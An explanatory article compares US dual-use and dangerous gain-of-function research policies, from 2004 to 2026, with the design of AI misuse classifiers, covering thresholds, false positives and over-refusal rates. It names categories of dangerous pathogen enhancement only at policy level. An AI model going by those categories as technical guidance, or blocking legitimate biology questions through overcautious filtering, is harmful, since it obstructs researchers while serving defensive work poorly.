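# Using dual-use research policy categories as labels for AI misuse classifiers

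## What research oversight and AI misuse filters each decide

Governments and research institutions use dual-use research oversight to identify life sciences projects whose results someone could use to cause harm, and to put those projects through extra review. AI companies, whose chatbots answer questions about biology, run misuse classifiers, which are models that score a request, an answer or a whole conversation for harmful content and can block it. A classifier learns from labeled examples, so someone has to define the labels. Government categories are an obvious candidate because governments have been defining dangerous research for two decades. Whether these categories fit depends first on how similar research oversight and misuse filtering are.

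The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) defines dual-use research as research done for legitimate purposes whose products or knowledge could be used for both good and harm. For example, a trade association might legitimately test a hundred front-door locks and publish a list of those that open with a screwdriver. Manufacturers could use the list to fix their locks, but burglars could also use it to choose which homes to break into.

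Much of biology is dual use in this loose sense, so the 2014 policy reserved oversight for a subset called dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The lock survey would not qualify, because a few burglaries do not threaten public health or national security. In July 2026, a new US policy replaced the DURC category with dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Roughly, DGOF research makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society.

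### A research project under review

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a virologist who wants a federal grant makes the first decision. Before submitting the proposal, the virologist must judge whether the project is DGOF research or could become it, and must attest to the answer in writing. If the project might qualify, the virologist takes it to the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with life science expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits for the funding agency.

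The agency then checks the attestations on every proposal it is considering funding, and looks for risky projects that the investigator and the institution missed. If a proposal has DGOF potential, the agency asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan that includes any changes needed to keep the experiment out of the prohibited category of DGOF research, which gets no federal money. Both documents go to a single government-wide review body, whose members have expertise ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement. That body makes a recommendation to the agency, which makes the final decision.

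After approval, the committee reviews the mitigation plan at least once a year. If it ever seems that the work may meet the DGOF definition, the investigator must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

Much of the reviewers' decision is a forecast. Under the 2026 policy, research has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood"; outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The U.S. Government's 2024 policy, which the current one replaced, used almost the same test. Two committees that understand the rule equally well could therefore disagree about the same proposal because they expect different outcomes from the experiment.

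The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that policies like these lack the force of law but become mandatory in practice once an agency writes them into the terms of a grant, and that they generally do not cover privately funded research. The 2026 policy goes slightly further by requiring an institution that takes federal life sciences money to also look for and report DGOF research that it funds from other sources.

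Much of the new process has not yet been put into practice. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance, and gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, states in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that projects already identified as potential DGOF research stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no such requirements in late November.

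### A chat message under a filter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the flu vaccine changes every year. One classifier may score the question, and another may score the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic built such a pair. The design is nearly two years old, but it shows each step clearly.

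The team starts by writing a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that list restricted and permitted content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model then writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers, to serve as labelled examples. The team translates and paraphrases these to produce more, and adds ordinary harmless queries so that the classifier does not learn to flag everything technical.

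The output classifier learns from the examples to estimate, after each token (a word or a piece of one), the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. This score is *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁ … *t*ₖ), where *t*₁ … *t*ₖ are the first *k* tokens and *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training penalises the gap between the score and the true label at every *k*, and adds a weighted term for ordinary next-word prediction as a regulariser. In use, the company sets a threshold, and the system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds it. One version of the training uses the highest score so far instead of the latest one, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

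The flu vaccine question should score low, and the user should notice nothing. The written definition doesn't set the cutoff for a low score, so a company that borrowed its definition from a government would still have to choose one.

A list of dangerous outcomes would also need to be supplemented with descriptions of harmless requests before it could guide a classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for user inputs, states that "a taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." Its constitution therefore pairs each harmful behaviour with legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion and high-level education, and its training set includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues likewise call permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, in which a system blocks or declines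 legitimate requests.

A classifier is one safeguard among several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts safeguards by function:

- **Capability limitation** keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing documents from its training data.
- **Behavioural alignment** trains the model to decline harmful requests.
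- **Detection and intervention** monitors what goes in and what comes out. Misuse classifiers belong here.
- **Access control** governs who can use the model and for what.
- **Supporting ecosystem mitigations** help other people defend themselves, for instance the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The taxonomy also has three levels: the model, the system around it, and society. A classifier works at the system level, so the company can retrain it or move its threshold without changing the model's parameters. When the classifier checks a request before the model answers, it is a provider-side filter in the strict sense. The Forum's entry on custom-trained classifiers already applies the policy concept to filters by suggesting that developers may screen for "concerning dual-use research." The same document warns that automated monitoring may produce many false alarms on legitimate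 scientific queries.

### The two decisions compared

| | Research oversight | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the decision | An experiment and its likely results | The text of a request, an answer or a conversation |
| Information available | The proposal, the names and affiliations of key staff, the safeguards, and the investigator's replies to questions | The text so far |
| Time | Up to 90 days for the government-wide body, or 30 in expedited cases, on top of the institution's own work | A fresh score with every token |
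| Effect of a positive label | Closer review, changes to the experiment, or no federal funding | A blocked request or an answer cut short |
| Appeal | Internal appeal under the 2014 and 2024 policies; no such clause in the 2026 policy | No appeal step in the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy |

The row on information probably matters most for reusing the categories. A committee knows who is asking, what laboratory they have and what they plan to do next, and it can ask for details if the proposal is vague. A classifier that receives only text must give the same sentence the same score whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a stranger. Companies can collect more than text, but the Frontier Model Forum counts identity verification and context-aware access as separate safeguards, and in July 2025 it listed both as experimental or proposed.

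The labels also serve different purposes. Under the U.S. Government's 2014 policy, the DURC label prompted a discussion of precautions. It was not to be "a negative categorization", and it generally did not mean that a project should stop or that its results should stay secret. The closest current category is potential DGOF research, which may go ahead after review. A filter that blocked every match with such a category would be much stricter than the policy that defined it.

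Institutions handled appeals themselves. The *Appeal Process* at UT Arlington, a public university in Texas, sends disputes to the vice president for research, who may consult outside experts and then either deny the appeal or ask the committee to reconsider. After that, the committee's decision is final. So even the older system mostly returned disputes to the committee that had made the original decision, though with new advice.

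The U.S. Government's 2026 policy does more to catch missed cases than to correct wrongly included ones. The government-wide body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, in which investigators declare that their work falls outside the category. The policy provides no comparable process for investigators who think a committee has wrongly placed their work inside it, although agency guidance could add one.

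### Measuring error and disagreement

A **false positive** is a harmless case that the judge labels harmful, and a **false negative** is a harmful case that the judge lets through. Raising a classifier's threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful.

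When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages that an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 messages in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless message in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 harmless messages along with the 95 harmful ones. Its precision is about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven blocks affect a legitimate user, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of the messages it scores.

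Suppose a committee with the same error rates receives 1,000 projects, 200 of which truly belong in the category. It would flag 190 of those and about one harmless project, for a precision above 99%. Real committees are unlikely to be that accurate, but they have an advantage because investigators have already set aside most of the irrelevant work. A definition that works well for a committee may therefore work badly on a stream of chat messages, even when it is applied carefully.

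These measures all assume that someone knows the right answer. For dual-use research the right answer is usually an expert's opinion, and experts differ. Researchers measure this with inter-rater agreement: how often independent judges give the same case the same label, corrected for chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

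An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the judges agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they disagree more than they would by chance. The measure works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, so it suits expert panels where not everyone rates everything.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot when a category is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 proposals and each marks 10 as "of concern", but only five proposals are marked by both. They agree on 90% of the proposals and differ on 10%. Of their 200 labels, 20 are "of concern", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 18% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.45, despite the 90% agreement.

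Following Krippendorff's advice, researchers usually rely on labels when alpha is at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80, and treat labels with a lower alpha as too unreliable to use. The two reviewers above would fall below both cut-offs. These cut-offs are conventions, and a sensible choice for a given task depends on the consequences of a wrong label.

### Content and intent

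A **content-based definition** classifies a text by the information it asks for or contains, regardless of who wrote it, while an **intent-based definition** classifies it by what the user means to do with that information. If a lock manufacturer and a burglar both ask which front-door locks open with a screwdriver, a content-based rule gives their requests the same label and an intent-based rule gives them different ones. Biology has both kinds of rule. The DURC definition assumes a legitimate purpose and depends on what the results would make possible, so it is close to content-based. The law on biological weapons, as a footnote in the U.S. Government's 2014 policy summarises it, depends on purpose, because it prohibits agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Classifier designers also use both. The constitution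 that Sharma and colleagues use lists kinds of content, whereas the harmless training examples in *HaloGuard 1.0* are worded much like harmful prompts but "differ in intent", which the classifier has to infer from the text.

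## The official categories of dangerous research, 2004 to 2026

The DURC definition is one of several that US officials and their advisers have written since 2004. Each combines some of the same four parts: the biological agents it covers (mostly microbes and toxins), the experimental outcomes that cause concern, how likely an outcome must be, and how serious the consequences must be. The agents and the likelihood test have changed a great deal, but the outcomes have changed much less. The seven in the current policy are nearly the same as the seven the government adopted in 2012.

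Officials did much of the rewriting in response to events. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that officials had developed each policy in reaction to the threat that seemed obvious at the time.

### From experiments of concern to DURC

After someone mailed anthrax to US politicians and journalists in 2001, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered how to keep terrorists from exploiting biology. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink.

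The Fink committee wanted informed scientists to discuss seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before anyone carried them out or published the full details. These were experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective; make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs; make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent; make a pathogen more transmissible; change the range of hosts it infects; help it evade diagnosis or detection; or enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee included no list of agents and no separate test of how much damage might follow.

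*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Research Council report, called for a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), which the 2012 and 2014 policies adopted with small changes. Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies reviewed the research they funded to identify DURC. The 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar job.

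Research had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It used one of 15 named agents and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium or the Ebola virus.
2. It produced, aimed to produce, or could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of seven effects.
3. Someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

The seven effects came mostly from the Fink committee's list. The new list no longer included turning an agent into a weapon as a separate item, and it added two effects: making a host population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

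All 15 agents were already on the longer Select Agent list of pathogens and toxins, which laboratories need federal registration to possess, use or transfer. The short list made the first condition easy to check, but it omitted some dangerous pathogens, such as the SARS coronavirus. Researchers who worked with that virus did not have to consider the other two conditions.

### Pandemic pathogens

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. A 2017 framework let the funding restart, provided a panel at the US health department first weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments (Reason magazine, 2025).

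The 2017 guidance described dangerous pathogens by their properties instead of naming them. A "potential pandemic pathogen" was one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and be highly virulent. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens circulating in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

The guidance could apply to a pathogen that was not on any list, but it covered only two kinds of enhancement and only threats to people. A project could fall under both the guidance and the DURC policies.

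### Category 1 and Category 2

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the two systems, continuing DURC oversight as Category 1 and pandemic pathogen oversight as Category 2. Research that met both definitions went into Category 2, which had an extra department-level review.

Category 1 had a much longer agent list than its predecessor. It covered every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's Risk Group 4 (the most dangerous of four groups) and most of Risk Group 3, with exceptions including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. It also covered agents without a risk group that require one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment. The number of outcomes rose from seven to nine, partly because the drafters split some of the old ones. They added making a toxin more toxic or producing a novel toxin, and moved the recreation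 of extinct pathogens to Category 2.

The consequence test also changed. In 2014 it covered results that someone could "directly" misapply. The U.S. Government's 2024 wording covered results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", and it dropped the requirement that the potential consequences be broad.

Category 2 applied to research expected to produce, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or an extinct pathogen that had pandemic potential. The underlying pathogen had to be likely to cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality", a less strict standard than the "highly virulent" of 2017. The listed outcomes were greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, and work with extinct pathogens or PEPPs that reviewers had already identified. A footnote named the two forms of smallpox virus and the 1918 influenza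 virus as the extinct and eradicated pathogens.

The 2024 policy also gave reviewers some help with negative cases by describing surveillance, vaccine research and production, and the development of antivirals against circulating human viruses as work that typically fell outside Category 2. The U.S. Government's accompanying guidance had the full agent list in one appendix and example scenarios in another. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of federal policy on risky pathogen research, gave the new policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

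### Fourteen months without a settled definition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and NIH had announced that it would apply the policy from that day. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that, until OSTP did so, it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research the 2024 policy would have covered.

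NIH's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) stopped new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the executive order, and a June notice extended the action to existing projects. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) reproduces the June notice's definition, which covers work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The executive order paired this definition with seven outcomes and a test of "significant societal consequences".

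The change of definition had practical effects. Forty projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The 2024 policy's exemption for the tuberculosis bacterium would have kept the tuberculosis projects out of Category 1, whatever the experiment. Scientists who object to the pauses point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

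OSTP approved the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after its deadline of early September 2025. The government published the policy on July 28. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

| Definition | Agents | Outcomes | Likelihood test | Consequence test |
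|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink Report, 2004 | No agent list | Seven kinds of experiment | The experiment "would" have the outcome | None |
| DURC, 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven effects | Produces, aims to produce, or "reasonably anticipated" to produce | Direct misapplication could pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences |
| Pandemic pathogen guidance, 2017 | Pathogens likely to spread widely and be highly virulent in people | More transmissible or more virulent | "Reasonably anticipated" | Part of the definition of the pathogen |
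| Category 1, 2024 | Select agents, Risk Group 4, most of Risk Group 3, and similar agents | Nine | "Reasonably anticipated": experts expect it with non-trivial likelihood | Misapplication, with little or no modification, could pose a significant threat |
| Category 2, 2024 | Pathogens with pandemic potential, including any the research may create | Four | Same as Category 1 | May pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security |
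| DGOF, 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven | Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving | Could result in significant negative societal consequences |
| Potential DGOF, 2026 | Any biological agent | Same seven | Could potentially result in | Same as DGOF |

### The 2026 definition, phrase by phrase

The U.S. Government now defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as work on a biological agent that both "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

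The term "biological agent" excludes very little. It covers microorganisms, infectious material such as prions, biologically derived toxins, and any component of a microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. It also covers agents that spoil food or damage equipment. In a notice to its researchers, UCLA (2026) interprets the policy as applying to all biological agents used in life sciences research. The rest of the definition therefore has to separate dangerous projects from ordinary microbiology.

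The three verbs cover different situations. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a vaccine still protects cattle against a virus. If the researchers plan to make a version of the virus that the vaccine doesn't stop, the project *seeks* a listed outcome. If they have no such plan but the work is quite likely to produce that version, the project has a *substantial risk of achieving* the outcome. If such a version appears unexpectedly, the project has *achieved* the outcome. A project can therefore become DGOF research after a committee has correctly cleared it.

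"Seeks" refers to the result the scientist wants from the experiment, not to how anyone plans to use that result. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker who design the same experiment seek the same result. In this respect, the definition is mainly content-based, unlike weapons law.

The 2025 executive order covered only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome, so the 2026 policy added the words about risk. The policy does not define "substantial". In ordinary English a substantial risk is larger than a non-trivial one, which would put the threshold for prohibition above the old threshold for review, but the text does not confirm that reading.

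The seven outcomes, slightly paraphrased, are:

1. enhancing the agent's harmful consequences;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of immunization, against the agent;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments in medicine or agriculture, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing the agent's stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
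5. altering the agent's host range (the species it infects) or tropism (the tissues or cells it infects);
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote adds that the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Otherwise the 2026 list is very close to the 2012 list, but it drops the older policies' exception for disrupting immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification. It also extends the item on extinct agents from the 15 named agents to any agent.

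Some of these outcomes also cover changes that make an agent safer. For example, a virus that loses its ability to infect human cells has an altered tropism. The definition relies on the consequence test to exclude such cases.

The U.S. Government explains "significant negative societal consequences" as an event that substantially harms a critical area or system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Smaller effects in several sectors can add up to a significant one. The policy sets no threshold for deaths or dollar losses, and no minimum probability for "could result in."

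Those effects "could include an information hazard", a term the policy does not define. Philosophers use it to mean a risk from the spread of true information. On that reading, an experiment might meet the consequence test because of what other people would learn from it, even if the agent never left the laboratory. The older DURC test depended on information throughout, since it was based on what someone could do with the knowledge or products of the research. In the 2026 definition, information is one of several possible routes to harm. Investigators must still consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, as well as biological and physical ones, when they assess a proposal.

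Under another footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the potential benefit of research that will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its potential negative consequences. Under the 2024 policy, a committee first decided whether a project belonged in a category and then weighed its benefits. The 2026 footnote makes that weighing part of the definition, so two reviewers who agree on every biological fact could disagree about whether an experiment is DGOF because one expects more from the resulting vaccine.

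The 2024 policy applied the expert test of "non-trivial likelihood" to the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The current policy applies it to "has the potential", a phrase that appears in neither the definition of DGOF research nor that of potential DGOF research. The phrase does appear elsewhere in the policy, including in the rule that an institution must set up a review committee if it proposes or supports research that "has the potential for DGOF". Agencies might apply the test to the definitions as well, which would be a sensible reading, but the text leaves this unclear.

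### DGOF and potential DGOF

Potential DGOF research involves the same agents, seven outcomes and consequence test as DGOF research, but includes any experiment that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. DGOF research must be intended to produce an outcome, actually produce it or have a substantial risk of producing it. Read literally, the definition of potential DGOF research covers all DGOF research, since anything with a substantial risk of an outcome could potentially result in it.

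A project's eligibility for federal money depends on where a committee draws this line. An investigator who fails to recognize and report unexpected DGOF research risks losing current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money, so cautious investigators have a reason to report doubtful cases.

The U.S. Government's policy is loosely worded in places. Its main table allows potential DGOF research after review. Every such project needs a risk mitigation plan, but the policy's definition of that plan says it is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Either the plan's changes are supposed to take a project out of both categories, or the second passage is a mistake. Investigators must also halt funded research that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which requires an expert to predict whether the research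 might fall into a category that is itself based on possibility.

### From lists to risk

The U.S. Government calls the 2026 policy "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biological research societies, describes a shift in focus away from a limited list of regulated pathogens and towards the potential consequences of research.

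Agents are now defined by their properties instead of by a list, although the 2017 guidance and Category 2 already described pathogens this way. Outcomes are still listed. Researchers can no longer start with a quick check of whether an organism is on the list, after which they could often stop.

A good argument for removing that step is that a list names only the agents its writers already worry about, and an experiment can make an unlisted microbe dangerous. The 2024 policy partly allowed for this by encouraging institutions to watch for worrying research on agents outside its list. But every life sciences project at a federally funded institution now needs a judgment about outcomes and consequences, including projects on organisms that no earlier policy mentioned.

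The health department announced that the U.S. Government had combined "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". One definition has replaced two categories with different agents, outcomes and thresholds, but it is harder to call the standard clear, because it relies on undefined terms such as "substantial risk". The policy also contains no worked examples and no list of work that typically falls outside it, only a general assurance that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Lipsitch, who had praised the clarity of the 2024 policy, said that the ways officials might implement the new one "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

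The 2026 policy leaves in force other rules that use agent lists. The Select Agent regulations still control who may hold listed pathogens and toxins. Export controls draw on the lists of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about 40 governments that agree on which pathogens, toxins and equipment should need an export license. The group's controls also cover some technical know-how, but they exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research. Both sets of lists identify materials well, but they are much less useful for judging whether a given experiment or explanation is dangerous.

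NIH is revising its risk groups, which supplied much of the Category 1 list. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed a new biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that contain the risk groups, and the comment period closed on October 19. The new policy would move the classifications to supplementary materials.

### Purely computational research

In its 2024 policy, the U.S. Government encouraged institutions to oversee some computational research voluntarily, whoever funded it. The government's advice covered models that could directly enable the design of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or a novel agent or toxin, and specifically mentioned artificial intelligence. It advised institutions to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead, and plan how to share the results responsibly.

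Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when that research develops models or software or uses them "to design novel forms of biological agents". The one exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a security risk. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of the computational work and would meet either DGOF definition.

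The policy therefore treats designing an agent differently from physically making one. A researcher can use software to design a novel virus without breaching the prohibition, but the funding rules apply if the same researcher proposes to build it. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban on its use in hazardous biological projects.

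A chatbot's answer contains no biological agent, so under this exemption it is not DGOF research, even if it describes an experiment that would be. Someone could still use the seven outcomes to sort such answers, but that would be a new use that the government has not endorsed.

### What was in place by early December 2026

The policy contains two different deadlines for guidance. Its introduction gives departments and agencies 180 days to issue guidance specific to their own missions. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. These could be two separate sets of documents, but the U.S. Government does not explain how they relate. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120-day deadline. Counting from July 20, the dates are:

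- **October 18, 2026** (90 days): agencies establish the government-wide review body.
- **November 17, 2026** (120 days): funding agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials compile the list of entities of concern.
- **January 16, 2027** (180 days): agencies issue their own guidance and put the policy into their funding terms, and institutions set up their committees.

The first two dates have passed. By early December, no NIH guidance had turned up, nor had any public notice that the review body exists, though agencies may have set it up without one.

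The 2025 suspension is still in effect. NIH has said that the government will lift it once agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist, and that flagged projects can then enter the new review process. Those projects are on hold because of notices that used the 2025 definition. The 2026 definition is official policy, but there is little public evidence yet of how reviewers will apply it.

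### Definitions outside the United States

The World Health Organization published a voluntary global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022. It describes dual-use research of concern (DURC), roughly, as research that is meant to be beneficial but could easily be misapplied to do harm. The framework sets out values and practical tools that governments, funders and laboratories can adapt, but no binding list of agents or outcomes. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) took it as a reminder that many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and structures to govern it.

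Canada relies on law more than the United States does. Anyone who works with pathogens above the lowest risk group generally needs a licence, regardless of who funds the work. Applicants for research licences must explain how they will manage biosecurity risks, including dual-use risks. Whether someone needs a licence depends on the agent, but the institution must then look for dual-use potential in the research itself.

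Germany's approach relies least on lists. Its main research funder and its national academy of sciences ask institutions to set up ethics committees for "security-relevant" research in every field, including the social sciences. The category covers work whose results others could directly misuse to harm people, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It names no organisms or experimental outcomes, so the committees must decide case by case what qualifies.

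## The case for taking labels from policy categories

Officials wrote these definitions to govern research, not chatbots. The best reason to use them anyway is that they come from outside the AI company applying them. A company that writes its own definition of dangerous biology can narrow it when customers complain and widen it after bad publicity, and outsiders may never learn of the change. A government category is public, and an accountable body has to defend it.

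The 2026 US policy illustrates that accountability. The U.S. Government must review the policy at least every four years. The government-wide review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. Critics can also dispute the policy's definitions because they are published. When the policy came out, the ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, complained that it "broadly defines several categories of research" that the country needs to fight infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

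Researchers will also know the categories, because the policy requires institutions to train them on DGOF research every year. A biology filter is likely to block biologists by mistake more often than most people, so it helps if the filter uses terms they already know from work. Developers who write their own schemes lose this advantage. *BioShield* (2026), which presents a firewall for biology chatbots, gives each query a harm score and a type, such as "Culture Queries" or "Dissemination Queries". *HaloGuard 1.0* has 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Both schemes may suit their filters well, but a user would have to learn each one separately.

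### From dangerous experiments to dangerous capabilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025) argues that AI developers should build on the work biologists have already done. The paper discusses evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, mainly for models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences.

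The case starts from the lack of a common industry approach to assessing biological risks. An earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), compared what twelve leading developers had made public by March 2024. Only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published both a detailed method for assessing biological risks and specific thresholds for acting on the results. Different groups tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats mattered.

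Biologists and officials have spent years on the very similar problem of how to keep the benefits of a technology while preventing its misuse. Pannu and colleagues add that AI models may speed up the kinds of experiment the policy categories describe, because they can replace some slow trial and error in the laboratory. If so, the categories are a good guide to which capabilities evaluators should look for.

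The 2024 version lists the seven DURC effects and matches each to things an AI model might do. For example, it matches altering an agent's host range to designing genes or proteins that change which species a pathogen infects. It matches recreating an extinct agent to helping with detailed laboratory protocols. It seems a chatbot could give that laboratory help in a conversation, while many of the other matches describe design work by specialized models.

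Some entries also cover useful work. Under transmissibility, Pannu and colleagues include using a pathogen's genome to predict how an outbreak would spread, which public health agencies would want to do. Listing it is reasonable in an evaluation, since measuring a capability does not stop anyone from using it, but a filter that blocked every message matching the entry would obstruct epidemiologists.

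The paper recommends that evaluators assess capabilities rather than engagement with particular pathogens, because a list of pathogens can create a false sense of security. It would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms. It calls the capabilities it proposes "generic" and says that someone still has to turn them into standardized tests, or evaluations will be too subjective. The 2024 version also warns against simply copying laboratory approaches and says that the older categories will probably miss risks that come from combining several AI tools.

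So the paper supports adapting policy categories written for experiments to describe model capabilities. For a classifier, the categories must be adapted again, from capabilities to individual messages, which the paper does not attempt.

### A precedent from chemistry

Anthropic's researchers took that further step for chemical weapons, starting from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that sorts chemicals into numbered schedules. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals most closely tied to weapons, which have few peaceful uses, and Schedule 2 lists others that pose a significant risk but have some legitimate uses.

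The constitution that Sharma and colleagues used for their automated tests classifies a conversation about any Schedule 1 chemical as harmful if it covers acquisition, production, formulation, or weaponization and delivery. Another rule, which applies to both schedules, covers ways of getting around purchasing and export controls. The company therefore took its list of substances from the Chemical Weapons Convention but wrote the list of topics itself.

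The company also wrote a long list of harmless topics, in three groups:

- **Harmless chemistry** includes school laboratory procedures, the safe storage of everyday chemicals, and "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".
- **Harmless topics outside chemistry** include gardening advice and writing a movie review.
- **Harmful topics outside chemistry** include making a fake ID and planning an assassination.

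The last group is on the harmless list because this classifier covers only chemical weapons, and "harmless" here means outside that category. Separate safeguards have to deal with other threats.

Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers with and without the examples generated from this list, and including them improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. They think the examples help the classifier recognize the harmless queries used to set its threshold. The treaty contains no such list, so a company that borrowed only the official definition would have had a much worse filter.

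The classifiers still made many mistakes on advanced chemistry. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a set of much easier exam questions. They blocked 3.4% of the inputs in real users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% the model itself refused. On ordinary traffic, they raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

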